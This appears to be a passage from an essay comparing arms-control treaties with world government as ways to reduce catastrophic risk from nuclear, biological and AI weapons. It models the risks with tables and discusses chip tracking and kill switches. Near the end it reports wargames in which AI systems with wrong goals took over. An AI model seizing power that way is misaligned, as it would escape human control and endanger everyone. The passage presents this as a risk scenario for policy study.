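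Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for world government. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that global institutions would reduce nearly all the main threats to human survival, but they say the size of the reduction is "difficult to predict". They regard a voluntary union of states and a world state with a monopoly of force as quite similar in this respect, which would put the share captured close to 100 per cent. However, they define a world system of governance partly by its success in making war between states much less likely. A treaty regime that did this would do most of what a world state could, but it is hard to know whether treaties would do it.

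The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that unification would help only modestly. As Jebari and Adler describe the argument, a world government would care about everyone, while the American government cares mainly about the 4 per cent of humanity who are American. The world government's incentive to prevent extinction would therefore be perhaps 20 times stronger, which Thorstad thinks is too little to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that unification would work mainly by ending the competition that makes states take risks. Their reply seems to explain arms races better, since governments in an arms race may care a great deal about survival and still feel unable to stop.

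### Three kinds of danger

The same model produces very different results for different weapons. For easier comparison, the next table keeps the present risk at 1 per cent a year in every case and changes the other inputs to fit what inspectors can see. AI has separate columns for the years when dangerous systems need enormous numbers of chips and the years when a small hidden cluster is enough.

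| | Nuclear-like | Biological | AI, early | AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty coverage | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Treaty effectiveness | 80% | 60% | 80% | – |
| Breakout risk added | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| **Yearly risk under treaties** | 0.29% | 0.80% | 0.34% | 1.00% |
| Original risk left by unification | 15% | 40% | 15% | 55% |
| Other risk added by unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
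| **Yearly risk under unification** | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| **Share captured** | 89% | 36% | 83% | 0% |

Reactors, enrichment plants and missile silos are hard to hide, so treaties can cover nearly all of the danger from nuclear-like weapons. The estimate is most sensitive to how effective the treaties are, which depends mainly on whether the great powers keep following the rules. Treaties are as safe as unification if they are 90 per cent effective, but at 50 per cent they leave a yearly risk of about 0.58 per cent, nearly three times the risk under unification. The gap changes less when internal conflict under unification is varied between 5 and 30 per cent of the original risk. A government that wanted to improve on New START would therefore gain more from making the next treaty last than from adding inspectors.

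**Biological weapons.** The gain from unification depends mostly on how much of the risk a world government would fail to remove, since even its inspectors might miss a small laboratory. If they cut the risk to 20 per cent of its original level, unification would lower the yearly risk by 0.55 points more than treaties would, three times the gain in the basic model. If 75 per cent of the risk remained, unification would add nothing. Treaty coverage matters less, since raising it from 30 to 80 per cent would lower the yearly risk by 0.3 points.

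Estimates of the danger vary too widely to be much help. Aird's (2020) database includes Toby Ord's figure of about 3 per cent for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, and another estimate of 0.0001 per cent for synthetic biology over the same period. Most estimates do not separate states' weapons programmes, which unification might stop, from terrorism, which might continue. Nobody seems to have estimated what better biological treaties would achieve.

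**AI.** The remaining gain depends heavily on how soon a few hidden chips will be enough to build a dangerous system. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's team that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's estimate that a secret Chinese project could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without clear evidence reaching Washington.

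Suppose training a dangerous system today would take all the world's AI chips a year. The hidden 1.5 per cent could train one in a year once the requirement had fallen 67-fold. That would take ln 67 / ln 6, or about 2.3 years, if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, and about 10 years if a research ban slows the improvement to 1.5-fold a year. Better chip tracking helps much less. Reducing the hidden part from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent would add only a year and a half at the faster rate, though almost seven years at the slower one.

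The next table uses the early and later risks for AI over 30 years. Under the present order, the risk of catastrophe in that time would be 26 per cent.

| Years until hidden chips are enough | Treaties | Unification | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 15.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 13.1% | 39% |
| 17 | 17.2% | 10.6% | 57% |

The timing greatly changes the share captured, but the gain from unification stays between about 7 and 9 points, because a world government would also lose much of its control once small clusters were enough. That gain depends mostly on how well the government could find those clusters. If it did no better than treaty inspectors, the gain in the ten-year case would be only about 1 point. In its later years, AI therefore becomes much like the biological case.

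A failed AI treaty could also leave the world worse off than no treaty. Companies would go on making chips while it was in force, so if it collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls these chips "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*. Kokotajlo thinks there might by then be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the treaty began. In the ten-year case, the treaty would do net harm over the 30 years if the risk after its collapse rose above about 1.3 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent under the present order.

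Plan A tries to prevent this by making the new chips easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the two could build them abroad, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each country could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking its rival's homeland.

Kokotajlo's team has tried out such agreements in role-playing exercises. About ten of its roughly one hundred games began with the United States and China wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. But in about two of them, the governments made little progress on safety and limited computing power without looking at how companies used it. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI systems with the wrong goals took over. The players invented these outcomes, so the games are better evidence of how a deal could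 fail than of how often it would.

The 30-year figures also assume that AI stays dangerous. Kokotajlo's plan is to use the pause to learn how to build superintelligence safely, with the help of AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. He thinks this would probably work if governments carried out the plan very well, but he doesn't expect them to solve the problem in time. If ten years were enough to solve it, the treaty would need to last only that long. It would then provide 82 per cent of the benefit of unification, and a world government would reduce the risk by only a further 1.4 points.
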